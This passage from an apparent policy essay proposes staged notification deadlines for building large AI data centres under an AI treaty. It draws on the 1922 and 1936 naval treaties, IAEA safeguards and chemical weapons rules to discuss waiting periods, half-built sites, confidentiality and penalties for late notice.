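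The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. Each power had to report to the others the dates on which it authorised a replacement ship, laid its keel and completed it. Reports were due "promptly", with no fixed number of days (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). The builder gave the ship's displacement and main dimensions as planned and again at completion, much as an AI treaty might ask for planned and then installed capacity.

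If a party built a warship for a country outside the treaty, it also had to report the date of the contract. This is an early precedent for treating a signed contract as the event that starts a duty to report.

Prompt reports gave plenty of warning because battleships were slow to build. The treaty allowed Britain two new ships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and each took more than four years from the laying of its keel to entering service. The same rule would give almost 14 months' warning at the invented AI site, but only about four months at a site whose owner approved the project and began a 122-day build on the same day.

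The London Naval Treaty of 1936 was stricter. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a government had to send the other parties its annual building programme and then detailed particulars of each ship, including its guns, engines and designed speed. It could not lay the ship's keel until four months after they had received both. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to report the change and wait another four months.

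A rule of this kind is easy to enforce because the other states know when the notice arrived and can watch for the start of work. But the treaty defined a month as 30 days, so the wait was 120 days, almost as long as xAI's whole project. At the invented site, a 120-day wait from approval would move the start of construction from 1 March to 1 May. Restarting the wait after every change would be worse for AI sites, because their owners often revise their plans. A treaty should therefore restart it only when the planned total rises substantially.

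The naval record is better evidence that governments can write such rules than that the rules restrain a rival. Japan signed the 1922 treaty but not the 1936 one. UK Parliament's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists ratifications of the 1936 treaty in June and July 1937, about two years before the Second World War began in Europe. That treaty also allowed a party at war to suspend its obligations.

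### A staged rule for AI sites

The five steps below combine the best features of these rules. The periods are judgments, chosen to give inspectors time to act without stopping a fast project for long.

| Step | Deadline | What the state supplies | First date at the invented site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 14 days after the first binding contract | Brief confidential notice of planned capacity and expected opening | 15 January, year 1 |
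| Construction | 30 days before work starts | Full design, with drawings, power, cooling, fibre ducts and every approved phase | 30 January, year 1 |
| Chips | 14 days before each delivery, then a count on arrival | Number, type and serial numbers | 18 July, year 1 |
| Commissioning | 14 days before a hall joins the network | Confirmation that the hall matches its design, for inspectors to check | 18 August, year 1 |
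| Updates | Every 90 days, and before a substantial addition or a new fast link | Current total, links and layouts | 30 November, year 1 |

The brief notice would reach the inspectorate seven and a half months before the first phase ran and thirteen and a half months before the site passed the threshold. The notice itself could be as short as the first notice of a nuclear plant. An IAEA guide describes one country where operators must supply that notice within 60 days of the government's decision to allow the plant.

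The full design is due later because the owner needs time to prepare it. Some details will still be missing, and the treaty should allow for that. In the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a note to Code 3.1 lets the agency and the state agree on a later date to complete any information the state cannot provide in full. A similar rule would distinguish an owner who files on time and marks the gaps from one who files nothing.

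The 30 days would still delay an owner who wanted to start work immediately. A 122-day project would take 152 days in total, compared with 180 under the nuclear period. The inspectorate could waive the rest of the wait once its staff were on site, since the 30 days are meant to get them there before the builders cover anything.

After the chips arrive, owners could report changes without sending a formal declaration each time. The IAEA guide describes an "electronic mailbox" in which a fuel plant's operator may record receipts, stocks and shipments every day. The operator cannot alter an entry later, and inspectors who arrive at short notice compare the latest entries with what they find. A data centre could record chip deliveries and removals in the same way. This would catch an owner who corrected the records only after hearing that inspectors were coming.

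### Sites half-built when the treaty begins

When a new treaty took effect, some sites would already have missed some of its deadlines. Suppose it entered into force on 1 November of year 1, when the invented site had 40,000 H100-equivalents running and another 40,000 in their racks. The 180-day notice for passing the threshold would have been due on 2 September, before the treaty took effect. If the owner filed on 1 December and had to wait 180 days, the third phase could not open until 30 May, three months late, although nobody had broken a rule.

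The 1936 naval treaty dealt with this by giving governments one month to report all ships under construction. They could also lay down ships they had already authorised without waiting the usual four months, provided they sent the particulars within the first month. A state has 60 days under nuclear rules to describe an existing or half-built plant, and 30 days under chemical rules to declare an existing Schedule 1 facility. The United States' arrangement with the IAEA, published by the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), sets a 45-day deadline for the questionnaire on a plant that the IAEA selects late.

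For AI sites, 30 days for the brief notice and 60 for the full design would be reasonable. Scher and colleagues suggest a faster start for the largest clusters, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They acknowledge that a staged start could give states more opportunities to hide chips. Their thresholds count the chips in place, so the invented site, with 80,000 on 1 November, would fall into the slower group. If the treaty counted planned capacity, the site's owner would have to file within 10 days.

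Inspectors should visit sites with open trenches and unfinished floors first, because a finished hall will look much the same a month later. Halls already running could stay open until their first inspection, but those still empty should follow the normal commissioning rule.

Generous terms for half-built sites would encourage owners to start as many as possible before the treaty took effect. The Washington treaty shows how to limit this. It named the battleships each power could keep and, with a few exceptions, required the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of their others, "built or building". The United States could finish two ships already under construction, but then had to scrap two older ones. The powers could also turn some unfinished ships into aircraft carriers. The treaty gave special replacement rights only to carrier tonnage that existed or was being built on 12 November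 1921, almost three months before the signing.

An AI treaty could likewise list unfinished sites and their planned capacities as of a date before negotiations ended. The full rule would apply to any capacity that an owner added to its plans after that date. The list would work only if governments agreed on it before signing, which would also test whether they were willing to exchange such information.

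### Paperwork and secrets

The filings themselves would be a small burden. A US government notice estimates that the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2024) for reprocessing plants takes 360 hours to complete. A reprocessing plant is one of the most complicated nuclear facilities, so the form for a data centre should take less time. The invented site would need a brief notice, a full design, four chip notices and four confirmations. Even at 360 hours each, those ten filings would take 3,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people, on a site that would cost about $5 billion at Epoch's rate.

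Delay would cost more. If inspectors used all 14 days at each of the four phases and the equipment stood idle throughout, the owner would lose about $26 million of the equipment's useful life. That is about half a per cent of the site's cost, but it gives owners a good reason to prepare their records before inspectors arrive.

Companies may worry more about their secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would limit inspections to those clusters, whereas the draft treaty's limit of 16 would also cover many smaller owners with the same fear.

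The treaty should also specify who receives which facts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, other members are entitled, on request, to the name, location and main activities of a declared Schedule 2 site, but not to its production capacity. Confidential filing for planned AI sites would instead give other governments the approximate capacity but not the exact location. The 1936 naval treaty kept all such information confidential until the government that supplied it chose to publish it.

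Once construction starts, there is less secrecy to protect, because land clearing and the exhaust gases of large generators can be detected from space. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to track rising emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. They reached levels far above those expected from the plant's permit. Similar measurements could help inspectors check a declared start-up date, though not at sites that run on grid power. The results also suggest that keeping the location of a gas-powered site of that size off the register would do little to hide it from a capable enemy.

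### Penalties for late notice

A notice may be late because a ministry is disorganised or because a state is hiding a cluster, and the treaty needs a response that suits both cases. The simplest would be to add the delay to the waiting time. If the notice due on 15 January arrived 90 days late, the first phase could not open until 30 November instead of 1 September. An owner who had already installed the chips would lose about $42 million from idle equipment. The penalty would grow with the delay and would not require a vote in a council where powerful states could block it.

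Governments could add their own penalties for companies that withheld information from them. Under the UK government's 2026 draft nuclear regulations, for example, breaching the duty to declare a plant's design would be an offence. Fines would matter most for the brief notice, because a ministry cannot report a contract it does not know about.

The treaty should penalize owners less if they declare a site late than if inspectors discover it first. If the penalties were equally severe, an owner who had missed the deadline by a month would have a reason to stay silent. Repairs after a fire or storm would need an exception. The 1936 treaty let a government replace a lost ship as soon as the other parties had received details of the replacement.

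Extra waiting time would not deter a state that never intended to declare its site, but an early deadline would at least put that state in breach during construction, which may be the best time to find the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the extreme case of a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It concludes that other states would have the best chance of detecting it during construction, by watching the few makers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables, and that finding it afterwards would be much harder.
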